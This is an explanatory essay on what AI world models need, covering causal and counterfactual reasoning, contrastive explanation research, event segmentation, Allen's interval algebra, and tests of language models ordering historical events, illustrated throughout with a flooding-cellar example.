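# Why AI world models may need temporal, causal and counterfactual reasoning

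## What is a world model, and what could be required of one?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a representation that a system can use to predict how its environment changes, including in response to the system's own actions. A chess program relies on one when it works out the position after each candidate move, as does a robot when it simulates a grasp before reaching for a cup. Engineers deliberately build world models into robots, driving software and game-playing agents. Researchers also search for them inside large language models, the text-trained networks behind chatbots, although nobody designed those networks to contain them.

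Much of the debate about world models is over what they should be able to do besides forecast. Several researchers hold that a model must also keep events in order, draw general rules from them, describe them at a useful level of detail, and correctly answer questions about what would happen if someone intervened and what would have happened had things gone differently. Some argue that a system without these capacities will act badly once conditions change, while others argue that people will not be able to understand it. These two arguments may not support the same capacities.

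The idea of a world model came from psychology. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) counted the power to predict events among the most fundamental properties of thought. It lets engineers design a bridge with a margin of safety instead of building one and waiting to see whether it collapses. Craik supposed that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out alternatives there before acting. In 1983 the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird published a similar theory of reasoning, in which people understand a scene or a sentence by building a mental model and think by manipulating it. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, brought broader requirements into the debate about neural networks by contrasting pattern recognition, which treats prediction as primary, with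 model building, which aims to explain what one sees and to imagine "what could have happened that didn't". The current use of the term in machine learning owes most to Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*. Their game-playing agent used one network to compress each video frame into a short code and another to predict the next code from the present one, the past and the agent's action.

### Three definitions

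*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that researchers do not agree on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic World Modeling* that results cannot be compared when a vision researcher judges a world model by how good its frames look and a reinforcement-learning researcher judges one by whether it improves performance on a task. Three of the definitions in use are relevant to what a world model needs.

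The least demanding definition requires a world model only to track the present state. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use the example of a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The network contains a world model if a simple function, typically a linear one, can recover a floor plan showing the robot's position from the network's internal activity. The function must be simple because a complicated one might work out the floor plan itself. There must also be no equally simple function that can recover the floor plan directly from the camera image, since then the network would have learned nothing. Li and colleagues do not require the network to simulate the results of actions. They also do not accept accuracy as proof of a world model. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table, and they see no use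 in saying that it has a model of the game.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and reward, a world model is expected to provide a transition function, P(s' | s, a), which gives the probability that the environment moves to state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation to this function with error within a stated bound, and distinguishes it from a representation of the state alone because an agent can plan with it. If the state includes everything relevant to the future, a planner can chain one-step predictions to predict how the environment will evolve under any rule for choosing actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) similarly describes a model of how an environment evolves and how that depends on the agent's actions, and adds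 that the model need not reproduce the world in full detail.

Ha and Schmidhuber's experiments give some idea of how much prediction adds to a representation of the current state. In a car-racing game, a controller that received only the code for the current frame averaged 632 points over 100 trials and wobbled off the track on sharp corners. When the controller also received the predictor's internal state, the average rose to 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. Foresight may not account for the whole gain, because the predictor's internal state also carries a memory of earlier frames, and the comparison does not separate the two.

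A full causal model is the most demanding of the three. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, contrast it with a purely probabilistic model, which describes only how variables are statistically related. A causal model also describes how they would behave if someone intervened to set any of them. A transition function lets a planner compare its available actions, while a causal model also lets it work out the effect of changing a variable that none of those actions can change. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, object that the common label is used for three different things: a predictor of what comes next, a representation that turns raw observations into usable variables, and a causal model of the mechanisms connecting those variables. Their own definition includes all three. For example, a robot at a table starts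 from a camera image, infers a red block and a blue block with their positions and velocities, then the relations between them (the red one leans on the blue one), and finally what affects what.

One way to compare the definitions is by the questions a person could answer with each sort of model. Jacob Andreas of MIT proposed a ranking on this basis, and Melanie Mitchell illustrates it with the solar system in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows their relative positions at different points in their orbits. Working out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity. The map, orrery and simulator correspond roughly to a state tracker, a transition function and a causal model.

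### A cellar that floods

A cellar under an old house is a better example for studying interventions than the solar system, where nobody can make any. Rain runs into the cellar and raises the water level. A rain sensor on the roof switches on an electric pump, which removes water but cannot keep up with heavy rain. When the water reaches a mark on the wall, a flood alarm sounds. The householder can override the sensor and control the pump manually. Groundwater also comes up through the floor, more on some nights than on others, and nobody measures it. An unobserved influence like this is called a disturbance.

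An event here is something that happens and has a start and an end, such as the pump running or the alarm sounding. Each of the five capacities that researchers ask of a world model corresponds to a question about the cellar.

| Capacity | What it involves | A question about the cellar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering events | Keeping track of what came before what | Did the pump start before the water reached the mark, or after? |
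| Induction | Inferring a general rule from particular observed events | The log covers forty wet nights. How far will the water rise on the next one? |
| Abstraction | Describing many detailed states by fewer, coarser variables | Is one number for the water level enough to foresee the alarm, or must the model follow every puddle? |
| Intervention | Setting a variable from outside, as opposed to observing its value | What will the water do if the householder switches the pump on by hand? |
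| Counterfactuals | Working out what would have happened in a past case had one thing been different and everything it did not affect stayed the same | Last night the pump failed and the alarm sounded. Would it have sounded had the pump run? |

A model that tracks only the current state cannot answer even the question about order. At midnight the pump is running and the alarm is sounding, but a perfect description of that moment need not include which started first. The householder needs to know because a pump that started late points to a faulty sensor, while one that started on time but could not keep up with the rain is too small.

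### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three levels, and much of the literature on causal world models uses his scheme.

At the level of association, one sees something and asks what else to expect. If the householder hears the pump from bed, she should expect high water, because the sensor runs the pump on wet nights and the pump never quite keeps up. At the level of intervention, one does something and asks what will follow. If she switches the pump on herself, the pump is again running, but she should now expect less water than if she had left it off. The noise is also no longer a clue to the weather, because the sensor didn't start the pump.

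A transition function can go wrong here. Suppose a system learns from a log that records the pump and the water but not the rain. Because a running pump goes with rising water in that log, the system will forecast a rise when the householder flips the switch. According to Kori and Russo, a learned P(s' | s, a) gives the effect of taking action a only if nothing unmeasured influenced both the action and the outcome; otherwise it is just a forecast. The log fails this condition because it omits the rain. Adding the rain, along with some wet nights on which the pump stayed off, would fix the error.

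The third level is counterfactual reasoning, which means looking back at a particular case and imagining that something had been different. For example, would last night's alarm have sounded if the pump had been running? Running the pump tonight won't answer this, because tonight's rain and groundwater are different. The householder has to infer from what did happen how much water was coming in last night, then work out what the same inflow would have done with the pump on. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses aspirin to distinguish counterfactuals from interventions. Whether an aspirin will cure my headache is a question about intervention, while whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache is a counterfactual question.

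Pearl's levels form a hierarchy because answers at a lower level do not generally determine the answers at a higher one. But only two of the five capacities have a level to themselves. The hierarchy ranks questions about variables that someone has already picked out, such as "pump" and "water level", and a system that starts from camera images has no such list. Kori and Russo therefore put finding entities and relations before the causal analysis, and do not attempt a causal graph over pixels. Abstraction and induction belong largely to that earlier step, and a system that fails there could never reach the causal analysis.

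### Required for what?

"A world model must represent causes" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The claim that a world model needs causal reasoning may mean that accurate prediction is impossible without it, at least under conditions like those in which the model learned. This is the hardest version to defend, because correlations can be enough. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on pictures like those in its training set, but its developers noticed that it was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when the picture included a ruler, because the malignant lesions in their data more often had one beside them. Similarly, someone who hears the pump can predict high water in the cellar for years without knowing which of the two affects the other.

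It may instead mean that a system needs causal knowledge to act well when conditions change. Richens and Everitt measure this by regret, the amount by which an agent's expected result falls short of the best achievable. An agent adapts if its regret stays small after an intervention in the process that produces its data. For example, if a timer replaces the cellar's rain sensor, anyone who relied on the sound of the pump to tell whether it was raining will be wrong about half the time, or worse.

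Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When researchers at Harvard and MIT blocked one per cent of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. A system can therefore give near-perfect output under familiar conditions without having a coherent model of the streets. The case is weaker evidence that a system needs *causal* reasoning, because by Quanta's account a consistent street map would have let the system reroute easily, and a map is the least demanding sort of world model.

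Finally, the claim may be about whether people can interpret the model. A model is interpretable if a person can use it to say correctly what it predicts, why, and what would change the prediction. A model with flawless forecasts can fail this test. The word "understanding" can cause confusion here. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* ranks understanding above prediction, but uses the word chiefly for the system's own grasp of entities, relations and mechanisms. A system might have that grasp in a form no person can read.

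Lake and colleagues use "should" in yet another sense. They list what a machine needs to learn and think as people do, and they say that their article has little bearing on AI that is not modeled on human cognition. Their list is a good source of candidate requirements, but it does not show that a system needs any of these capacities to predict or adapt.

### Models in behaviour and models on the page

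Some researchers have doubted that a capable system needs a model at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued around 1990 that the world is its own best model, and that a machine can do without an internal copy if it keeps sensing and reacting. The cellar's rain sensor works this way. It starts the pump when it rains but has no representation of water. A stranger who watched it for a month could still guess that rain is bad for this cellar, so the sensor's behaviour encodes a fact about the house that the sensor itself does not represent.

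Richens and colleagues claim that general agents contain world models, in the sense that an outsider can recover approximate transition probabilities from an agent's choices between goals. They prove this for a certain class of agents, and the proof doesn't require the agent itself to compute a transition function. Li and colleagues require more, because they look for a model that can be read from inside the network. Oh calls a model explicit when it has a separate dynamics function that designers can run forward to get forecasts, and implicit when the system's internal representations capture predictive regularities without exposing such a function.

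Ha and Schmidhuber's predictor is explicit, meaning that anyone can give it a state and an action and get a forecast. Their system gave the field its vocabulary, but Li and colleagues point out that a network of this type does not necessarily contain a world model by their definition.

An explicit model can still be unreadable. The car-racing predictor consists of some 422,000 numerical parameters, and running it produces a forecast but no explanation. *Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rovai, 2026) describes a more readable system, which keeps a log of events and fixed rules for replaying them. A user can find out what depended on an object by removing it and seeing which events no longer occur, and can inspect every step. However, Rovai reports that the approach does worse than learned models at predicting far ahead and at inferring properties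 that nobody observed directly, which in the cellar example would include the groundwater.

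## Why would people need causes and alternatives to understand a model?

A system that logs every event may still leave its user puzzled. The householder with the flooded cellar doesn't want a record of the whole night. She wants to know why the alarm sounded when she had expected the pump to cope. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems intelligible to people, often start from questions like hers. Their argument for causes and alternatives has three premises:

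1. People who want something explained ask why it happened rather than something else.
2. A good answer cites a cause that made the difference between the two.
3. A model that represents neither causes nor alternatives cannot supply such an answer.

If so, people could not question such a model the way they question one another. The argument is only about interpretability, so it could hold even if a system needed no causal knowledge to predict or act well.

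### Facts and foils

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and concluded that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one event happened instead of another. Philosophers call the event that happened the fact and the one that didn't the foil. Questioners often leave the foil unstated, but whether an answer is good depends on it. For example, "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it shut, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

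A foil makes the explainer's job easier. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. A full explanation of why it labelled a picture "beetle" would have to cover the legs, eyes, wings and lack of a stinger. But to explain why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to point out that the animal has six legs. The explainer can also use the foil to work out which part of the program the person doesn't understand.

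According to Miller, the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber don't accept that all why-questions have a foil. They hold that people often ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and that a good answer then traces an unbroken chain of causes. They associate contrastive questions with surprise. Rephrasing the curious person's question as "why this rather than not this?" doesn't help, because the philosopher Peter Lipton showed that answering it amounts to listing all the causes, which loses the advantage of a contrast. It is safer to say that people ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. That covers many of the cases that matter for AI systems, and Lim and Dey found in user studies of context-aware applications that people commonly asked "Why not ...?"

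A contrast can also be between two events that both happened. "Why did the alarm sound last night but not on Tuesday, when it rained just as hard?" compares two nights that are both in the log. The answer is that the pump ran on Tuesday and failed last night. Reaching it requires knowing that pumps lower water, but not working out what would have happened on an imagined night. Questions like this one are therefore exceptions to the way Oh and Miller classify "Why?", which Oh places at the counterfactual level of Pearl's hierarchy and Miller at the same level in his own classification of questions.

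### What people count as a cause

Miller found that people who ask why something happened want causes, and that statistics alone don't satisfy them. A student who asks why she got 50 per cent on an exam won't be content to hear that most of the class did too. People also want very few causes. The psychologist Denis Hilton charted a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash and found more than 20 events and 30 causes, of which people mention one or two. They tend to choose abnormal causes. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded without oxygen in the atmosphere, but oxygen is there at every launch, so people cite the faulty seals. So a model that displayed its entire causal graph would not yet have explained anything to a layperson.

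Many of the studies behind these findings asked people to rate or complete explanations of short written stories. They show what people expect and like in an explanation, not what helps them understand. *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) instead tested whether people use alternatives to decide what caused what. Participants watched overhead clips of billiard ball A striking ball B, which then went through a gate or missed it. In a preliminary study with 18 clips, 41 people judged whether B would have gone through if A had not been there, and another 41 judged whether A had caused B to go through or prevented it. The two groups' average answers correlated at 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. But the clips also differed in what actually happened, so people might have based their causal judgments on that alone.

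The first main experiment, with 82 people, ruled this out by pairing clips in which the balls moved identically. In both clips of one pair, A knocked B off course. Participants thought A had prevented B from going through the gate when a brick was out of B's way, but not when the brick would have blocked B anyway. Other pairs differed only in whether a teleport that could carry B to the gate was on. Judgments about causes again followed what would have happened without A, with a correlation of 0.95 overall, 0.99 among people who answered the counterfactual questions first, and 0.92 among those who judged causes first. The 0.92 is better evidence because those people had not yet been asked to think about alternatives.

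People seem to answer counterfactual questions by running an imprecise simulation. When Gerstenberg and colleagues removed ball A in a physics program and let B's path wobble slightly at random, the program matched people's counterfactual answers more closely (0.96) than exact physics did (0.86). *What would have happened?*, a follow-up with similar clips, distinguished whether B would go through the gate if A weren't there from whether B would have gone through if A hadn't been there. A block in front of the gate sometimes moved, so the answers to the two questions differed, and only answers to the second, backward-looking question were enough to explain people's causal judgments.

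The evidence from more complicated scenes is more mixed. In the second main experiment, 41 people watched 32 clips with two possible causes and rated how responsible each ball was for the result. A model based only on whether the result would have been different without the ball predicted these ratings poorly, with a correlation of 0.61. In one clip, ball A knocked the target through the gate a moment before ball B would have done the same. The target would have gone in without A, yet almost everyone gave A close to the highest rating and B zero. Gerstenberg and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.87 by also testing whether a small shift in the ball's starting position would have changed exactly where and when the target arrived, and whether the ball alone would have been enough to produce the result. Their model's rating for A in that clip was still too low.

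They compared it with a rival that used ten features of what actually happened, such as speed and contact, and no alternatives. The rival reached 0.77, worse than the full counterfactual model but better than the simple one. Its most important feature by far was whether a ball had transferred force to the target, which coincides exactly with the test of shifting the ball's starting position. So some of the full model's success may reflect participants' attention to what they saw. Older work is also divided. Thomas Shultz concluded in 1982, from experiments with adults and children in several cultures, that a plausible mechanism matters more to people than whether one event depends on another. David Mandel found in 2003 that people pick events that were necessary for an outcome when asked how to undo it, but events that were sufficient when asked for its cause.

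Still, the paired clips are hard to explain unless people compare what happened with an alternative. They may have to do so whenever the cause is something that did not happen, as in "The alarm sounded because the pump didn't run", where the pump produced no event for a log to record. *A counterfactual simulation model of causation by omission* extends the approach to such cases in three further experiments.

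These experiments support the premise about what people treat as a cause. They did not measure whether an explanation improved anyone's understanding, and none of the participants was trying to understand an AI system.

### Rules, examples and analogies

People also explain things without mentioning causes. Someone could give the householder a rule (the alarm sounds when the water reaches the mark), an example (it sounded on three other nights, and each time the sensor was dirty) or an analogy (the cellar is like a bath with the tap running and the plug half out). Miller's survey also covers explanations by category, such as that a pen contains ink because it is a pen. In experiments by Prasada and Dillingham, people thought this kind of answer explained a bee's stinger, which is part of being a bee, better than it explained a mark that a beekeeper had painted on the bee. Vasilyeva and colleagues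 found that people prefer the type of explanation that suits their task.

Miller's review cannot show that non-causal explanations are inadequate, because it excludes them from its scope. It also defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the *cause* of a decision, so a person needs causes to understand a model by definition, regardless of experimental results.

A better reason for wanting causes is that interpretability here includes knowing what would change a prediction. The householder can use the rule that a running pump means high water to predict a flood, but not to work out how to stop it. Examples have the same limitation. If the three earlier nights all had a dirty sensor and a full moon, the list doesn't show which one matters. The bath is a good analogy because its water rises and falls for the same reasons as the cellar's. Rules, examples and analogies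 can be enough to predict what a model will do, but to change the result, a person needs causal knowledge from some source.

### Who has to know the causes?

The counterfactual reasoning needed to understand a model can come from the person rather than the model. In *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, Gerstenberg (2024) lists three things a person needs to simulate a counterfactual: a mental model that can generate events, the ability to make an imaginary change to it, and the ability to work out the consequences. In the billiard experiments, the observer supplied all three. The balls had no representation of anything, but people could still say why they moved as they did. In the same way, an electrician can explain why the cellar's rain sensor failed to start the pump.

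The premise about what a model must represent also combines two separate questions. "Why did the alarm sound?" is about the cellar, and a model can answer it only if it represents something about how cellars flood. "Why did the model predict the alarm?" is about the model. A true answer might be that it did so because the log showed the pump running, and that it would have predicted silence if the log had shown the pump off. This answer cites a cause and a contrast, although the model may have learned only a correlation. Similarly, "because of the ruler" correctly explains why the network classified skin lesions as malignant when there was a ruler in the picture, even if the network represents nothing about what causes cancer.

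The premise is therefore false as stated. To understand a model, people need causes and alternatives to be available somewhere, whether in the model, in a tool built to examine it, or in their own knowledge. Their own knowledge helps a great deal with billiard balls and rain sensors, but it doesn't help with hundreds of thousands of unlabelled numerical parameters. For those, the model or the tool must supply the causes and alternatives.

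### Satisfying and false

A model that answers why-questions could still mislead people, because they do not judge explanations mainly by how likely they are to be true. Miller describes experiments in which Tania Lombrozo gave people a patient's symptoms and asked them to choose between one disease that explained all the symptoms and several diseases that each explained some of them. People preferred the single disease. The preference weakened when she told them how common each disease was, but it persisted in cases where the combination was more probable. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better for winning a user's trust. An engineer who did this would increase trust by giving people a less accurate idea of how the system works.

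Trust can also fall as understanding improves. Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations of why a program had recommended certain songs, varying how accurate and complete the explanations were. Miller reports that people understood the program best when the explanations were both accurate and complete. Complete but partly inaccurate explanations improved understanding more than accurate but incomplete ones, yet reduced trust. A study that measures only satisfaction or trust may therefore reveal little about understanding.

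### A user study with a reverse world model

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, measured understanding and satisfaction separately. They wanted to help people who cannot retrain an agent but can rearrange its surroundings. In their hypothetical example, a user wonders why a robot won't do as expected with a pallet. An ordinary world model can predict what would have happened if the robot had done as expected, but that doesn't help much because the user already knows what should have happened. A picture of the same scene with a pallet of another colour would show the user that the colour affects what the robot does.

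To produce such pictures, Singh and colleagues trained a second model on the agent's recorded experience in reverse order. Where a transition function gives P(s' | s, a), the reverse model gives P(s | s', a), the probability that the agent had been in state s given that it took action a and ended up in state s'. Bayes' rule shows why this contains information about the agent's preferences:

P(s | s', a) ∝ P(s' | s, a) × P(a | s) × P(s)

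The middle term on the right is how often the agent chose that action in that state, so states in which it often did what the user wanted score highly. The last term is how often the state occurred in training, which favours familiar scenes. The picture is therefore closer to a typical case in which the agent would have acted as expected than to a strict counterfactual about that one scene.

Singh and colleagues recruited 70 people online, aged 19 to 73, and randomly assigned 33 to a control group and 37 to a treatment group. Participants watched an agent fail to make coffee, or make it inefficiently, in a simple video-game world. The recipes used odd ingredients, such as lava, so that participants could not rely on common sense to work out what had gone wrong. The researchers had trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, then altered something. Both groups saw a video and four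 snapshots, but the treatment group also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated image of what the agent had expected. Participants then had to identify the problem by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a one-in-sixteen chance of being correct.

| Change to the kitchen | Correct with images | Correct without | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
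| Non-essential object missing | 27% | 3% | 11.9 | 0.006 |
| Essential object in a new place | 86% | 33% | 12.8 | 0.00001 |
| Essential object out of reach behind an obstruction | 62% | 27% | 4.4 | 0.003 |
| Essential object missing | 84% | 42% | 7.0 | 0.0003 |
| All four together | 65% | 27% | 5.1 | below 0.00001 |

The odds ratio is the odds of a correct answer with the images divided by the odds without them. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the images had no effect. The effect is large in every scenario, though the first row compares ten people with one. The combined p-value is less reliable than it looks because the calculation treats each person's four answers as if they came from four different people.

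This is evidence of understanding, at least of the kind needed to diagnose a fault. The groups took about the same time, 3.55 minutes per scenario with the images and 3.68 without. In questionnaires afterwards, the treatment group reported more satisfaction (p ≈ 0.004), more trust (p ≈ 0.03) and less mental effort (p ≈ 0.0001), but Singh and colleagues give no effect sizes for these. The higher trust is a little worrying, because both groups had watched the same agents go wrong in all four scenarios, and being able to say why an agent failed is not a reason to rely on it.

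The study also leaves open whether alternatives were what helped. The control group received no explanation, and the agents had encountered only one version of their kitchen, so the generated images would have looked much like that kitchen before anyone changed it. A plain photograph of the original kitchen, which is an explanation by example, might have helped people spot the difference just as well. A third group with such photographs could have settled this. Singh and colleagues also suggest that their images could help people control an agent by changing its surroundings, but no participant could put the missing object back and see whether the agent then made the coffee.

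## Why must a world model keep events in order?

Finding a fault usually means finding out what happened first. Suppose the householder comes down one morning to a flooded cellar, a dead pump and no electricity. Two accounts of the night fit what she sees:

- The power failed, the pump stopped, and the cellar flooded.
- The cellar flooded, the power failed, and the pump stopped.

The right repair depends on whether the power failed before or after the water rose. If the power failed first, the power cut probably caused the flood, and a back-up battery for the pump should prevent the next one. If the water rose first, the power cut cannot have caused it. The pump was probably too small for the rain, and the water then shorted a socket. In that case a battery would be a waste of money, and the better repair would be to install a bigger pump and move the sockets up the wall. A model that stored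 the night's events without their order could not help anyone choose between these repairs.

A cause cannot come after its effect, so knowing the order of events narrows down the possible causes, but it does not identify the cause. When two events tend to occur together, the earlier may cause the later, the later may cause the earlier, or something else may cause both. Knowing the order rules out only the second possibility. For example, a storm might cut the power to a cellar's pump at nine and by ten send in more rain than the pump could ever have removed. The power cut came before the flood, but the cellar would have flooded without it. Or the householder might hear the forecast and carry her wine upstairs an hour before the water comes in. The approaching storm led to both events, but a program that always treated the earlier event as the cause would wrongly predict that moving the wine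 would flood the cellar.

The order in which someone learns of events can also mislead. If she sees the water at seven and finds the power off at eight, that is no evidence that the water came first.

How much a world model needs the order of events depends on what it is for. A transition function can do without it if the state is complete. Given the current water level in the cellar, the power supply and the condition of the sensor, the forecast for the next hour is the same regardless of what happened overnight. Order helps prediction when the model cannot observe part of that state and has to infer it from the past, as when the pump's late start suggests a faulty sensor. Order is harder to ignore when the model is used to choose actions, because many goals consist of ordered steps. Turning off the electricity before wading in is safe, but wading in first may not be. Order also matters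 for explanation, since a model that mixes up what happened before and after the flood cannot be used to explain why the cellar flooded.

### Where one event stops and the next starts

We have to decide what the events are before we can put them in order. The water in the cellar rises and falls continuously, with no clear point at which "the flood" starts. It may have started before the power cut if we count from when water first seeped through the floor, but after the power cut if we count from when it reached the mark on the wall. Both accounts of the householder's night could therefore be true.

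People divide time into events without much effort. The psychologist Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues explain how in their event segmentation theory, which *Organisation of event files* summarises. In this theory, an event starts and ends when an observer perceives it to. The observer keeps a working model of the current event, uses it to predict the near future, and compares the predictions with what happens. When the predictions become inaccurate enough, the observer perceives a boundary and updates or replaces the model. *Dynamic prediction during perception of everyday events* gives the example of a hot dog cooking over a fire. For the first few minutes anyone can predict that it will slowly get warmer, but then it browns quickly, and it is hard to tell exactly when it will burn. In the cellar, the pump's steady hum is easy to predict until it stops.

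People largely agree on where the boundaries between events are. According to *The effect of spatial boundaries on memory in a virtual environment*, Newtson and Engquist found strong agreement when they asked people to mark breakpoints in short films of human activity. In later work, people placed boundaries consistently even when retested after a year. People who segment an activity well also tend to remember it better and to be more competent at everyday tasks, though these correlations don't show that segmenting well causes either. Boundaries tend to fall where the place, time, characters, causes or goals change. *How the brain segments experience* cites evidence that people remember information near a boundary especially well.

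People can agree on event boundaries without there being one correct list of events. *Episodes, events, and models* recounts a proposal by Newtson and his colleagues that some boundaries are sharper than others and that events contain smaller events. Making tea, for example, includes opening a cupboard and filling a kettle. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* also treats it as an open question which signal prompts people to update their model of an event, with prediction error as one candidate.

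If Zacks and colleagues are right, an AI system that makes predictions can already divide its experience into events by starting a new one whenever its prediction error jumps. Those events may not match the ones people pick out, even if the system predicts well, so a householder who asked about "the flood" might get an answer about something else.

### Allen's thirteen relations

In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen published an algebra for reasoning about the order of events, which treats each event as an interval of time, not an instant. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* that Allen designed it for understanding language and for planning, where exact dates and durations are rarely available. Intervals are useful in the cellar example because "the flood started before the power cut" does not specify whether the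 flood was still going on when the power failed. If it was, the power cut could have made it worse.

Any two time intervals X and Y stand in exactly one of 13 relations. Twelve of these form six pairs of converses, where one relates X to Y and the other describes the same arrangement by relating Y to X. For example, if the alarm sounded during the flood, the flood contained the alarm. The thirteenth relation, "equals", is its own converse.

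| X to Y (converse) | Condition | Example from the cellar |
|---|---|---|
| before (after) | X ends before Y starts | The pump's run is over before the alarm starts |
| meets (met by) | X ends exactly when Y starts | The pump's run ends at the moment the power cut starts |
| overlaps (overlapped by) | X starts first, Y starts before X ends, and X ends first | The flood starts while it is raining and outlasts the rain |
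| starts (started by) | Both start together and X ends first | The power cut and the pump's outage start together, and the pump stays off after the power returns |
| during (contains) | X starts after Y and ends before it | The alarm starts and stops while the cellar is flooded |
| finishes (finished by) | Both end together and X starts later | A faulty sensor starts the pump late but stops it when the rain stops |
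| equals | Both start together and end together | A working sensor runs the pump for exactly as long as it rains |

The algebra can be used to derive an unobserved relation from two observed ones, an operation called composition. Suppose the pump's run met the power cut, and the power cut overlapped the battery-powered alarm. The pump stopped when the power cut started, and the power cut started before the alarm did. So the pump's run was before the alarm, whatever the exact times.

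Often composition only narrows the possibilities. If the rain overlapped the flood and the flood overlapped the power cut, the rain may have been before the power cut, met it or overlapped it, so the householder can't tell whether it was still raining when the power failed. That matters if she suspects the storm caused the power cut. Of the 169 ways to compose two relations, 97 give a single answer. Composing "before" with "after" leaves all 13 relations possible.

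Composition can also expose an impossible timeline. Say the householder reports that the flood was before the power cut, a neighbour reports that the power cut was before the pump's outage, and the pump's log puts the outage before the flood. Any two of these reports could be true together. All three cannot, because following them round means that the flood ended before it started:

flood ends < power cut starts < power cut ends < outage starts < outage ends < flood starts

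Sakhawat and colleagues describe the general test. A program translates each relation into constraints on when events start and end, merges the times that must coincide, and looks for a loop with at least one strict "earlier than". If it finds one, no timeline fits. The test is fast and exact when every pair of events has one definite relation. When the reports leave several possible relations for some pairs, the problem becomes NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

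A loop shows that at least one report is false, but not which one. Reports without a loop may still all be made up, and both accounts of the householder's night are free of loops. The algebra also leaves out lengths of time. A power cut a minute before the flood and one a month before it both count as "before", although only the first is a plausible cause.

### Sorting events whose dates the model knows

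*Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) is motivated by a problem in finance. Analysts who test a language model's forecasts on past data sometimes instruct it to use only information from before a certain date. The model can't follow that instruction reliably unless it can tell the order in which events happened.

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman took more than 1,000 events from Wikipedia's timeline of the twentieth century and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for the year of each. They discarded the events it got wrong and drew 100 of the rest, one for each year. GPT-4.1 then had to put shuffled lists of these events in order, with 20 trials for each length of list. An exact match means the whole list was in the right order. They also report Kendall's tau, the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of reversed ones, divided by the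 total number of pairs. The last column below shows tau converted into the share of pairs in the right order.

| Events in the list | Exact-match rate | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 94% |
| 20 | 0 | 0.87 | 93.5% |
| 50 | 0 | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.66 | 83% |

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman emphasise the collapse in exact matches, but the last column shows that the share of correctly ordered pairs hardly changes between five and 20 events. A list of 20 events contains 190 pairs, so even a model that orders 94 per cent of them correctly will almost never get the whole list right. GPT-4.1's mistakes are more surprising because it had given the right year for every event and could have produced a perfect list by sorting the years. Spacing the events further apart, often by 50 years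 or more, helped only a little. The exact-match rate was 0.55 for five events, 0.20 for ten and zero for 15 or more.

Lists of US presidents gave a different pattern. GPT-4.1's exact-match rate fell from 0.87 for five presidents to 0.36 for ten and zero for 30 or more, but its tau rose from 0.93 for 20 presidents to 1.00 for all 43 in the study. On the full list, it nearly always got the order right but made mistakes about who belonged, with 95 per cent of its answers including presidents who were not on the list. GPT-4.1 probably relied on a memorised sequence, as Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman suggest, much as someone might have to recite the alphabet from A to say whether Q comes before N.

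The models did much better when they reasoned more before answering. GPT-5 ordered every list of presidents perfectly at medium and high reasoning effort. At low effort it made one mistake, in a list of 25, and at minimal effort it did about as badly as GPT-4.1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was perfect with extended thinking and no better than GPT-4.1 without it. These results are for presidents only, so for lists of ten they should be compared with GPT-4.1's score of 0.36 on presidents, not its 0.10 on twentieth-century events. Having memorised a list of presidents also helps greatly with this task. In the one reasoning trace that Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman describe, Claude wrote out the presidents' terms of office, marked the names that were not on the list, and then gave its answer.

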